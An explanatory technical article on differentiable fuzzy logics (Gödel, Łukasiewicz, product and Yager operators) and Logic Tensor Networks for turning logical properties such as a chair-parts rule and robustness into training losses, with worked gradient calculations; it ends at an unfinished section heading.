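# Differentiable fuzzy logics for training neural networks on logical constraints

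## Why turn a logical property into a training loss?

A differentiable logic is a formal language for stating requirements on a neural network, together with a translation that turns each requirement into a number that training can improve. The oldest and best-studied translations come from fuzzy logics, in which a statement can be partly true. Engineers use them for property-driven training, in which the network learns from examples while a second term in its training objective pushes it towards satisfying a requirement written as a formula, called a specification or property. A property might rule out certain manoeuvres for an aircraft controller, or forbid a vision system from reporting a traffic light as red and green at once.

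### Networks, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. We write f(x; θ) for the output on input x, where θ stands for all the parameters.

Training is a search for a good θ, and it needs a measure of badness. A loss is a function that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, with lower values better. For classification the common choice is cross-entropy, which comes to −log p when the network gives probability p to the correct class: about 0.11 for p = 0.9, 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every parameter, so it records how the loss would respond to a small change in each one. A gradient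 step then moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose the loss is (θ − 3)², with a single parameter θ. At θ = 1 the loss is 4 and the derivative is −4. With η = 0.1, one step moves θ to 1.4, where the loss is 2.56. After enough steps, θ settles near 3. But if the derivative is zero, the parameter doesn't change, however large the loss is.

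### Two properties

The first example is a rule about concepts, from van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. Parts of a chair are cushions or armrests:

∀x, y: chair(x) ∧ partOf(y, x) → cushion(y) ∨ armRest(y)

The symbols ∀, ∧, ∨, → and ¬ mean "for all", "and", "or", "if … then" and "not". Suppose a network is given a picture of two objects. Its confidence is 0.9 that the first is a chair and 0.95 that the second is part of the first, but only 0.5 that the second is a cushion and 0.1 that it is an armrest. Ordinary training can't use this picture because nobody has labelled it, but a supervisor who knows the rule can still use it to correct the network. If the network is right about the chair and its part, its confidence in "cushion" or "armrest" is too low. The natural fix is to raise its confidence in "cushion", the more likely of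 the two.

The second example is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input should not change the output much. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, write it for a fixed data point x₀ as

∀x: |x − x₀| ≤ ε → |f(x; θ) − f(x₀; θ)| ≤ δ

where |·| is the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image, the condition on the left allows every pixel to move by up to ε. The formula has rivals. One common version for classifiers asks that the correct class keep the highest score throughout the region; another asks that its score stay above a fixed threshold. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, observed that work on adversarial attacks had produced numerous notions of robustness, some of them never stated outright. To call a network "robust" therefore means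 little until someone has written the formula down.

For a given picture, the chair rule applies to a handful of objects, while robustness is a condition on every point in a box around x₀. Almost none of those points appear in any data set.

### What a formal verifier returns

A network crisply satisfies a property when the property holds for it in the ordinary yes-or-no sense. To check the chair rule on one picture, we convert the network's confidences into yes-or-no labels and evaluate the formula. Robustness is harder to check, because testing inputs one at a time can reveal a failure but can never prove that there are none. A formal verifier is a program for checking properties like robustness. It takes a network, a region of inputs, a condition on the outputs and usually a time limit, and returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that the condition holds at every point of the region.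 A counterexample is a specific input in the region at which the condition fails, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. "Unknown" means that the program ran out of time or could not decide, and is not evidence for or against the property.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of the field's annual competition. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182 in the main track. It computes bounds on the network's possible outputs over a region, and splits the region into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. The files that specify the properties describe violations. For robustness, a file describes an input inside the box for which a wrong class scores highest. An "unsatisfiable" result therefore means that the property holds, which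 confuses newcomers. Verifiers can also make mistakes. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but they still counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. In the longer term, they want to make each tool produce a proof that others can check.

### Why data alone is not enough

A neural network can break a rule even when every example it was trained on obeys it. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 22 driving videos, in which road users and traffic lights carry labels from a list of 41. It introduced 243 logical requirements for those labels, most of which forbid a pair, such as red and green on the same traffic light. It kept only requirements that every annotation in the data set satisfied, so the models never saw a violation in training. Six video-recognition models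 of the day were then trained on the data. A label counts as predicted when the model's confidence exceeds some threshold, and at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of each model's predictions broke at least one requirement.

That figure needs careful interpretation because a prediction has to meet all 243 requirements at once. Two of them require certain labels to be present, so at a high threshold a model can fail just by predicting too few labels. Still, better recognition did not ensure fewer violations, as one of the more precise models broke the rules more often than a less precise one.

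A network can classify accurately and still fail a robustness check on every image tested. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with no logical term in the loss. The networks classified 97.6% of test images correctly. The researchers then used a verifier to check, for a random sample of test images, whether the correct digit would keep the top score under any change of up to 0.2 per pixel. The verifier proved the property for none of the images and never returned "unknown", so it had found a counterexample for every one. Results for other properties were only somewhat better. On a data set of clothing photographs, networks with 87.4% accuracy provably kept garments and footwear apart for 19% of the sampled images, under changes of up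 to 0.1 per pixel.

These are small networks, but larger models have the same problem. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, examined six industry-scale image models from OpenAI and Meta and found them generally not robust to everyday edits such as JPEG compression or a change of brightness. Chat models that accept images are also vulnerable. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, reports near-zero performance under attack for models without robust training. One bad input is enough to refute a "for all" property, so these studies can show that it fails without proving anything about a whole region.

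Cross-entropy loss compares a network's outputs with labels only at the training points, so two networks that agree at those points get the same loss even if one of them breaks the logical property everywhere else. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary training as agnostic to verification properties. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that a network cannot, even in principle, learn robustness from data alone, because the formula ranges over inputs outside the data.

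A rule about the labels of a single prediction can also be enforced by leaving the network unchanged and correcting its output. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried this too, and it guarantees that no corrected output violates the rule. But the network learns nothing from the rule. It is also hard to see how editing a single output could repair robustness, which relates the outputs across a whole region of inputs.

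### Why "true" and "false" give no gradient

A penalty that is 0 when the property holds and 1 when it fails does not work as a training loss, because it is flat as a function of the confidences except for a jump at the threshold where a label starts to count as true. Suppose that threshold is 0.6. In the chair example, the labels for a chair and for a part of it then count as true, but "cushion" and "armrest" both count as false, so the rule is false and the penalty is 1. Raising the confidence in "cushion" from 0.5 to 0.55 is an improvement, but the penalty is still 1.

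A flat function has derivative zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss with respect to the parameters is a product of derivatives, one for each stage of the calculation, so a single zero factor makes the whole product zero. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023) describes the same problem for any function that turns a real number into 0 or 1, since its derivative is zero almost everywhere and its output keeps the sign of the input but loses the magnitude. One solution, the straight-through estimator of the paper's title, keeps the 0-or-1 value but replaces the true derivative with an artificial one.

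Differentiable logics instead replace the true-or-false value with a real number. Capucci and colleagues argue that this also suits neural networks better, because their properties are typically claims about distances or errors. Under a yes-or-no test, one function can pass while an almost identical one fails because it slightly exceeds the limit.

### Degrees of truth

In a fuzzy logic, every statement has a truth degree, a number between 0 (fully false) and 1 (fully true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives "Petr is young" as a typical candidate for a statement with a degree in between. Fuzzy logics are usually truth-functional, meaning that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. Probabilities are not, since the chance of two events occurring together also depends on how they are related. Treating a network's confidence of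 0.9 in "chair" as a truth degree is therefore a slightly loose modelling decision.

Logicians have agreed on what a fuzzy "and" must look like. A t-norm is a function T that takes two truth degrees, returns a third, and obeys four axioms:

- T(a, b) = T(b, a), so order does not matter (commutativity).
- T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c), so grouping does not matter (associativity).
- If b ≤ b′ then T(a, b) ≤ T(a, b′), so making one part truer never makes the whole less true (monotonicity).
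- T(1, a) = a, so a fully true part changes nothing (1 is the neutral element).

The axioms make every t-norm match the ordinary truth table for "and" when its inputs are 0 or 1. Neutrality gives T(1, 1) = 1 and T(1, 0) = 0, and by monotonicity T(0, 0) cannot exceed T(1, 0), so it is also 0. T-norms can differ for inputs between 0 and 1, but none can exceed the smaller of its two inputs, because T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a and likewise T(a, b) ≤ b.

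If "not a" is defined as 1 − a, every t-norm T gives a fuzzy "or" called its t-conorm, S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). This follows from De Morgan's law, by which "a or b" is equivalent to "not (not a and not b)". Three pairs of t-norm and t-conorm matter most.

| Logic | a and b | a or b | not a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 − a |
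| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a |

The last column departs from mathematical fuzzy logic, where the Gödel and product systems normally use a negation that sends 0 to 1 and everything else to 0. That negation is again a flat function with a jump. Van Krieken and colleagues instead use 1 − a throughout, which has a constant derivative.

All three logics agree with classical logic on 0 and 1 but differ on the values in between. If a has degree 0.5, then "a and a" has degree 0.5 in Gödel logic, 0.25 in product logic and 0 in Łukasiewicz logic.

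Now the chair rule, for the pair of objects in the picture. Read "if A then C" as "not A, or C", which is one of several fuzzy readings. In product logic "chair and part" gets 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and "cushion or armrest" gets 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55. The negation of the first is 0.145, and the final "or" gives 0.145 + 0.55 − 0.145 × 0.55, or about 0.615. The same steps in the other two logics lead elsewhere:

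| Step | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair and partOf | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.855 |
| cushion or armRest | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| whole rule | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.615 |

The same network and rule thus get three different truth degrees. Unlike the yes-or-no penalty, all three respond when "cushion" goes from 0.5 to 0.55, rising to 0.55 in Gödel logic, 0.80 in Łukasiewicz logic and about 0.65 in product logic. Raising "armrest" by the same amount instead leaves the Gödel value unchanged, because max depends only on the larger input.

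The formula begins with "for all", so a full evaluation must also pool the results for every pair of objects, using another function called an aggregator. Van Krieken and colleagues multiply the product-logic results for all four pairings of the two objects and get 0.612. The derivative is largest for the confidence that the second object is a cushion, the same confidence the supervisor would have chosen to correct.

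Subtracting the rule's truth degree from 1 gives a logical loss, which falls as the rule becomes truer and can be added to the ordinary training loss. Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, write the combined objective as α · (cross-entropy) + β · (logical loss), where the constants α and β weight the data and the property. Gradient steps on this sum reduce both losses, or trade one against the other where they conflict.

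The logics are much older than this use of them. Jan Łukasiewicz published a three-valued logic in 1920, and Emil Post published a system with any finite number of values in 1921. These were the first explicit many-valued logics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*. Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski followed in 1930 with what is now called Łukasiewicz logic, and the Gödel connectives trace back to a 1932 remark by Kurt Gödel. The field takes its present name from Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets of 1965. None of these logicians had gradients in mind, and researchers began using the connectives to train neural networks only around 2016, when Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced Logic Tensor Networks.

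## How do Logic Tensor Networks turn rules into a loss?

Logic Tensor Networks translate a knowledge base, a collection of facts and rules, into a single truth degree that training can raise. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) introduced the method in *Logic Tensor Networks*. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) reworked it in a longer paper with the same title, and the later versions described below start from this 2020 version. Both papers write their formulas in Real Logic, which looks like first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"), but every symbol stands for numbers or a function on numbers.

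### Symbols become vectors and networks

A *grounding* assigns numerical meanings to symbols. (Logicians normally use that word for replacing variables with particular objects. Here, the result of such a replacement is called an *instance* of the formula.) The grounding maps an object such as o₁ to a vector, for example the features that a vision network has extracted from one region of a photograph. It maps a predicate, the name of a property or relation, to a function that takes vectors and returns a number between 0 and 1. For "partOf", this function is usually a trainable neural network. Given the vectors of o₂ and o₁, it might output 0.95, which is then the truth degree of partOf(o₂, o₁).

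In the 2016 version every predicate had the same architecture:

P(v) = σ(uᵀ tanh(vᵀWv + Vv + B))

Here v joins the vectors of all the predicate's arguments, and u, W, V and B are trainable parameters. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The term vᵀWv multiplies features of one object by features of another, so the output can depend on how well two objects match. Badreddine and colleagues dropped the fixed architecture and allowed any function with outputs in [0, 1].

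The vectors can be trainable too. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez tried this on a group of 14 people. They had facts about who smoked, who was friends with whom and, for eight of the people, who had cancer, but no measurements of anyone. Training had to learn up to 30 numbers for each person along with the parameters of the predicates. The first experiment used only the facts, and the second added general rules such as "smoking causes cancer" and "friendship is symmetric". The cancer rule contradicted the facts, because two of the smokers did not have cancer. In classical logic this would make the knowledge base useless, since everything follows from a contradiction. Training instead gave the cancer rule a truth degree of 0.77 and the other general rules more than 0.9. It also predicted cancer for the two smokers among the other six people, whose medical records were missing.

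Connectives act on truth degrees as in the earlier chair calculation. Badreddine and colleagues recommend using the product logic and computing "if a then b" as 1 − a + ab, the value of "not a, or b" in that logic.

A variable stands for a list of objects, usually the current batch of training data. If x ranges over three objects and y over two, then "chair(x) ∧ partOf(y, x)" yields a 3 × 2 table of truth degrees, one for each pair of objects. A quantifier collapses such a table with an aggregator.

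### Quantifiers become averages

Badreddine and colleagues use the generalised mean for "there exists" and the generalised mean error for "for all". For truth degrees a₁, …, aₙ and an exponent p ≥ 1, these are

there exists: Mₚ = ((a₁ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

for all: Eₚ = 1 − (((1 − a₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − aₙ)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The second formula, Eₚ, treats 1 − aᵢ as the error of instance i, its distance from full truth. With p = 2, Eₚ is one minus the root-mean-square error. As p grows, Mₚ approaches the largest input and Eₚ the smallest, which are the classical meanings of "there exists" and "for all". Van Krieken and colleagues point out that the two quantifiers become indistinguishable at p = 1, because both formulas reduce to the ordinary average.

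A task from Badreddine and colleagues shows why the exponent p matters. They trained a digit classifier on pairs of handwritten digits, labelled only with the sum of the two. If the sum is 3, the rule is that there exist digits d₁ and d₂ adding up to 3 such that the first image shows d₁ and the second shows d₂. There are four candidates: 0 and 3, 3 and 0, 1 and 2, 2 and 1. A perfect classifier gives one of them truth degree 1 and the others 0, which makes M₁ only 0.25, M₂ 0.5 and M₆ about 0.79. A high exponent gives a more sensible truth degree, but early in training it mostly reinforces whichever candidate has the highest truth degree under the random starting parameters. Badreddine and colleagues got their best results by raising p gradually from 1 to 6.

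### The chair rule in full

The previous section evaluated the chair rule for one pair of objects. The full formula ranges over both x and y, and with two objects in the picture it has four instances. In product logic, the truth degree of each is

1 − chair(x) · partOf(y, x) · (1 − cushion(y)) · (1 − armRest(y))

With the confidences that van Krieken and colleagues assume, the instances come out as follows.

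| x | y | chair(x) | partOf(y, x) | cushion(y) | armRest(y) | Truth degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ | o₁ | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9992 |
| o₁ | o₂ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6153 |
| o₂ | o₁ | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9964 |
| o₂ | o₂ | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9998 |

Multiplying the truth values of all four instances gives the 0.612 from the previous section. Three of the instances are almost fully true only because the network assigns a low truth value to "y is a part of x".

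The derivative for cushion(o₂) comes almost entirely from the second row, whose truth degree rises at a rate of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.7695 as cushion(o₂) rises. Multiplying this by the product of the other three factors, 0.9954, gives 0.7660. The last row also contains cushion(o₂) and adds 0.0002, for a total of 0.766. The same calculation gives 0.426 for armRest(o₂), −0.426 for chair(o₁) and −0.403 for partOf(o₂, o₁). So lowering the network's confidence that o₁ is a chair would also raise the rule's truth degree, but raising its confidence that o₂ is a cushion would raise it fastest.

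Van Krieken and colleagues print these numbers as derivatives of the loss, which they define as minus the truth degree. Recomputing them shows that the printed signs are those of the truth degree's derivatives. The derivative of the loss with respect to cushion(o₂) is −0.766. Gradient descent subtracts this derivative times the learning rate, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the confidence from 0.5 to 0.577, and the truth degree of the rule rises to 0.671 if nothing else changes. Using the printed sign would lower the confidence to 0.423 and make the violation worse.

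The second-largest derivative in size is −0.498, for partOf(o₁, o₁), the claim that the chair is a part of itself. This is odd because the network's confidence in that claim is already only 0.001. The derivative would have little effect in a real network, however. If a sigmoid produces the confidence s, the chain rule multiplies the derivative by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at s = 0.001. The derivative with respect to the sigmoid's input is then about 0.19 in size for the cushion and 0.0005 for the chair as a part of itself.

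Replacing the product with the generalised mean error gives the same four instances a combined truth value of 0.903 for p = 1, 0.808 for p = 2 and 0.695 for p = 6. The lowest truth value among the four instances is 0.615. At low exponents, the three instances where the rule does not apply hide most of the failure in the fourth.

### Guards

Badreddine and colleagues added guarded quantifiers, which exclude instances that fail a condition before aggregating the rest. In one of their examples, the condition restricts a rule about piano players to people under ten. The condition must be a yes-or-no test on known data. Excluded instances contribute to neither the truth degree nor the gradient.

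In classical logic, the guarded formula "for all x under ten, φ(x)" is equivalent to "for all x, if x is under ten then φ(x)", but in Real Logic their truth degrees can differ. Suppose there are three people, of whom only the second and third are under ten, and φ has truth degrees 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. In the "if … then" version, the first person counts as 1, so the average is (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.833. The guarded version averages only 0.7 and 0.8, which gives 0.75. If nobody is under ten, the guarded "for all" returns 1 and the guarded "there exists" returns 0 by convention.

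Logic Tensor Networks also add diagonal quantification, which pairs objects at the same position in two lists, such as each image with its own label. Without it, a statement about images and their labels would range over every combination of image and label in the batch.

### One loss for the whole knowledge base

Each formula in the knowledge base now has a truth degree. One more aggregator, SatAgg, combines these into a single number, and the loss is

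L = 1 − SatAgg(truth degrees of all formulas)

This replaced a 2016 scheme that gave each formula an interval in which its truth degree should lie. The loss was the distance from the actual truth degree to that interval, summed over a finite set of instances.

Labelled examples need no separate loss, because a label is a formula too. To teach a network that an image shows a nine, we add "nine(img₁)" and perhaps "¬eight(img₁)" to the knowledge base. Badreddine and colleagues' simplest demonstration is a classifier A that has to separate points near the centre of a square from the rest. The knowledge base has two formulas: A holds for all positive examples, and "not A" holds for all negative ones. With p = 2 in the quantifiers and in SatAgg, the loss simplifies to

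L = √(½ · mean of (1 − A(x))² over the positives + ½ · mean of A(x)² over the negatives)

This is an ordinary root-mean-square error in which both classes have equal weight, however many examples each contains. Satisfaction differs from accuracy. If A outputs 0.7 on every positive example and 0.3 on every negative one, a threshold of 0.5 classifies them all correctly, but the truth degree of the knowledge base is only 0.7, so training will keep moving the outputs towards 1 and 0.

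Treating labels and rules alike can cause problems when the rules outnumber the formulas that carry labels. Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023), in *logLTN*, trained a network to name objects in photographs and say which was part of which, using 57 rules about parts and wholes and only three formulas for the labels. With p = 2 in the aggregator, training satisfied the rules at the expense of the labels. The network assigned objects to types that the rules barely constrain, such as "background", and predicted that no object was part of another, which breaks very few rules. Its accuracy in naming types fell to 1.9%.

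### What "for all" means over a sample

The chair rule has only four instances in a picture with two objects. Most rules have far more, and training evaluates them on one mini-batch at a time. Van Krieken and colleagues warn that this makes the calculation unsound, because the same formula gets different truth degrees in different batches. For example, suppose the chair rule's four instances are split into two batches and p = 2. The batch in which x is o₁ gives 0.728 and the batch in which x is o₂ gives 0.997. Their average is 0.863, whereas all four instances together give 0.808. For batches of equal size and p above 1, the average over batches is never lower than the value for the whole set, and is usually higher.

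Even on the full data set, Eₚ can be close to 1 when the universal statement is false. If one of n instances is completely false and the others are completely true, Eₚ is 1 − n^(−1/p), which is 0.99 for 10,000 instances and p = 2. Badreddine and colleagues describe a low p as reading "for all" as "for some", and a higher p as reading it as "for most". They train with p = 2, because a stricter reading would make the optimiser focus on outliers, and switch to p = 5 when they query a trained network. With p = 5, the same example gives 0.84.

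For robustness the gap is wider still, since even a truth degree of 1 would establish the property only at the sampled points.

### Repairs near 0 and 1

The operators can cause problems at truth values of 0 or 1, where their derivatives can be zero or require division by zero. For example, the derivative of the generalised mean error with p = 2 divides by the square root of the summed squared errors, which is zero when training has made every instance fully true.

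Badreddine and colleagues' remedy is to move the inputs slightly away from the ends. For a small positive ε, they define

π₀(a) = (1 − ε)a + ε and π₁(a) = (1 − ε)a

The first keeps values away from 0, and the second keeps them away from 1. The researchers call the result of applying them as follows *stable product* Real Logic. Negation stays 1 − a.

| Operator | Formula | Trouble spot | Inputs after the repair |
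|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | ab | zero derivatives at a = b = 0 | π₀(a), π₀(b) |
| a or b | a + b − ab | zero derivatives at a = b = 1 | π₁(a), π₁(b) |
| if a then b | 1 − a + ab | zero derivatives at a = 0, b = 1 | π₀(a), π₁(b) |
| there exists | Mₚ | unbounded terms when all inputs near 0 | π₀ of each input |
| for all | Eₚ | unbounded terms when all inputs near 1 | π₁ of each input |

The repair slightly changes the logic. The stable "and" of a and 1 is (1 − ε)a + ε, which is slightly more than a when a is below 1, so 1 is no longer a neutral element and the operator is no longer a t-norm. A "for all" formula also can't quite reach truth degree 1, even when every instance does.

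### logLTN: computing in logarithms

Multiplying the truth degrees of all instances is a stricter way to compute "for all", and van Krieken and colleagues favour the product for its gradients. But the product of 1,000 truth degrees of 0.4 is about 10⁻³⁹⁸, which standard floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, although it can represent the product's natural logarithm, about −916. The usual fix is to add logarithms at the outermost "for all" and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. This fails for formulas like (∀u P(u)) ∨ (∀v Q(v)), where the inputs to "or" would be logarithms instead of truth degrees.

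In logLTN, Badreddine and colleagues keep the entire calculation in logarithms. "And" becomes a sum, since log(ab) = log a + log b. "Or" and "there exists" use an operator called LogMeanExp,

LME(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/α) · log((e^(αx₁) + … + e^(αxₙ)) / n)

where each xᵢ is the logarithm of a truth degree aᵢ. Because e^(α · log a) equals aᵅ, this is just the logarithm of the generalised mean with exponent α. The more common LogSumExp leaves out the division by n, and its results can exceed zero. In one test a knowledge base reached a log truth of 5, a truth degree of about 150. LogMeanExp never exceeds the largest input. In return, "true or false" is no longer fully true: with α = 2 it gets about 0.71.

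For "for all", logLTN takes the mean of the logarithms instead of their sum, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the truth degrees. The four instances in the chair table would get 0.885 instead of 0.612. Averaging gives rules the same weight regardless of how many instances they have. Badreddine and colleagues sorted 801 tumour samples into five clusters, using rules that included "every sample belongs to some cluster" and "every cluster contains some sample". With sums, the first rule contributes 801 terms to the loss and the second only five, and training on the product with summed logarithms ignored the second. Unlike the generalised mean error, the geometric mean also falls to 0 if a single instance has truth degree 0, however large the batch.

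Negation is the awkward case. Computing log(1 − a) from log a means leaving the logarithmic scale and coming back, and at single precision σ(20) rounds to 1, so the logarithm of its negation comes out as minus infinity. For a predicate that ends in a sigmoid there is an exact alternative,

log(1 − σ(z)) = log σ(z) − z

which gives about −20 here. It works only directly on a predicate, so logLTN first rewrites each formula until every "not" stands immediately before one. The rewriting relies on De Morgan's laws, which fail for this mixture of operators. If P and Q both have truth degree 0.5, then "not (P and Q)" gets 0.75, while "not P or not Q", with "or" as a maximum, gets 0.5. Badreddine and colleagues proved that, with the exact product and maximum, the rewritten formula never scores higher than the original. A high score for the rewritten formula therefore still counts in favour of the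 original.

On their three test tasks, logLTN came first or second on every measure. The stable product's results depended heavily on the choice of p.

### A close relative and later versions

Van Krieken and colleagues place Semantic-Based Regularization, by Michelangelo Diligenti, Marco Gori and colleagues, in the same family as Logic Tensor Networks. Both evaluate first-order rules with fuzzy connectives and train on the result. Semantic-Based Regularization adds the rules as a regulariser, an extra penalty beside a conventional loss on the labelled examples, whereas a Logic Tensor Network can express the examples as formulas too.

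Serafini and d'Avila Garcez credited a 2012 paper by Diligenti's group with the idea of treating constraints and examples uniformly as supervision. They saw their handling of "there exists" as part of what was new in their own method. The earlier method turned "there exists" into a finite "or" over known objects. They instead rewrote "everyone has a friend" as friend(x, f(x)), where f is a trainable function (a Skolem function, in logic) that returns the features of a typical friend, who need not be in the data. Badreddine and colleagues' aggregator went back to known objects, which brought the two methods closer on this point.

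The most recent version, *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, August 2026), lets formulas refer to positions in a sequence or a graph, for example to require that whatever holds in one video frame also holds in the next. It also allows soft guards, which weight each instance by a truth degree instead of admitting or excluding it. In the chair example, "chair(x) and partOf(y, x)" could serve as the guard and "cushion(y) or armRest(y)" as the rule. The three irrelevant pairs would then have almost no weight, and with p = 2 the truth degree would drop from 0.808 to about 0.55, which reflects the network's mistake more fairly.

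sLTN also offers an alternative to using SatAgg in the loss. SatAgg can reach a high value while a few rules stay badly violated, especially if rules conflict, so sLTN can instead compute a gradient for each rule separately and combine the gradients with a procedure that reduces conflicts between pairs of them. The default truth value of "if a then b" also changes, to 1 when a ≤ b and b/a otherwise. Rinaldi and Serafini list further extensions by other groups, including operators for temporal logic, new families of connectives and a version for federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data. They present sLTN as an initial framework, illustrated on small examples, and leave systematic testing to future work.

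For evaluation, sLTN has a setting that replaces the smooth operators with hard ones, such as the minimum for "for all" and the maximum for "there exists". When the predicates return only 0 or 1, this setting reproduces ordinary yes-or-no logic on the objects in the batch. Rinaldi and Serafini advise against training with it.

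## How does the choice of t-norm change the gradients?

Minimum and maximum, the hard operators that Rinaldi and Serafini keep for evaluation, are the "and" and "or" of Gödel logic. All t-norms agree at 0 and 1, but a network in training produces values in between, where the derivatives differ widely. For the same input values, one t-norm can pass the whole gradient to a single input while another gives every input a gradient of zero.

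### Four conjunctions at two points

The partial derivative ∂T/∂a measures how fast the truth degree of "a and b" rises when a rises and b stays fixed. Since the logical loss is 1 minus the truth degree, a gradient step changes a and b in proportion to their partial derivatives.

The Gödel conjunction min(a, b) has derivative 1 with respect to the smaller input and 0 with respect to the other. The Łukasiewicz conjunction equals a + b − 1 when a + b is above 1, so its derivative with respect to each input is 1. When a + b is below 1, the conjunction is constant at 0, so both derivatives are 0. The product conjunction ab has derivative b with respect to a, and a with respect to b.

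A fourth option is the Yager family, which dates from 1980:

T(a, b) = max(1 − ((1 − a)ᵖ + (1 − b)ᵖ)^(1/p), 0), with p ≥ 1

For p = 2 this is 1 minus the straight-line distance from (a, b) to the fully true point (1, 1), clipped at 0. For p = 1 it is the Łukasiewicz conjunction, and as p grows it approaches the Gödel one. Wherever the value is above 0, the chain rule gives

∂T/∂a = (1 − a)^(p−1) · ((1 − a)ᵖ + (1 − b)ᵖ)^(1/p − 1)

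so for p above 1 the lower input gets the larger derivative.

The disjunctions follow from De Morgan's law, S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). The two minus signs cancel when we differentiate, so the derivative of "or" at (a, b) equals the derivative of the matching "and" at (1 − a, 1 − b). In the table, d is √((1 − a)² + (1 − b)²) and r is √(a² + b²). Swapping a and b gives the derivatives with respect to b.

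| Logic | Derivative of "a and b" with respect to a | Derivative of "a or b" with respect to a |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if a < b, 0 if a > b | 1 if a > b, 0 if a < b |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if a + b > 1, 0 if a + b < 1 | 1 if a + b < 1, 0 if a + b > 1 |
| Product | b | 1 − b |
| Yager, p = 2 | (1 − a)/d if d < 1, 0 if d > 1 | a/r if r < 1, 0 if r > 1 |

The examples below use the points (0.9, 0.2), where a is nearly true and b is mostly false, and (0.3, 0.2), where both are mostly false. Each pair lists the derivative for a, then the one for b.

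| Logic | "and" at (0.9, 0.2) | "and" at (0.3, 0.2) | "or" at (0.9, 0.2) | "or" at (0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Łukasiewicz | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Product | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.7) |
| Yager, p = 2 | (0.12, 0.99) | (0, 0) | (0.98, 0.22) | (0.83, 0.55) |

Suppose a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 acts directly on the truth degrees a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, whose conjunction fails because b is low. The Gödel step raises b to 0.3 and leaves a unchanged. The product and Yager steps do nearly the same but also raise a slightly. The Łukasiewicz step raises both by 0.1, so half of the correction goes to a, which was already nearly true.

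At (0.3, 0.2) the Łukasiewicz and Yager conjunctions have truth degree 0, and a small change in either input leaves it at 0, so training changes neither input. The product step raises a by 0.02 and b by 0.03. Each input's derivative equals the other input, so two low inputs both get small updates. The correction is therefore weaker than at the first point, although the conjunction is further from true, which Van Krieken and colleagues call "not a sensible learning strategy".

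For "or", they find the product more intuitive. Its derivative with respect to a is 1 − b, so the less true b is, the more strongly training pushes a up. The Łukasiewicz "or" has zero gradient once a + b exceeds 1. This seems reasonable at (a, b) = (0.9, 0.2) but less so at (0.6, 0.5), where neither input is clearly true. The zero gradient can also matter for robustness, because the search for a nearby input that violates the property follows gradients too. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that fuzzy logics do badly partly because their gradients vanish as soon as a constraint is satisfied, but the experiments could not separate this cause from others.

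The chair rule shows the same contrast. For the pair of objects that violates it, Gödel logic gives a derivative of 1 to "cushion" and 0 to the other three confidences. Łukasiewicz logic gives 1 to "cushion" and "armrest" and −1 to "chair" and "part of". Training would therefore change all four confidences by the same amount, including the two that the supervisor has no reason to doubt. Product logic again gives "cushion" the largest derivative and the others smaller ones.

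### Single-passing operators

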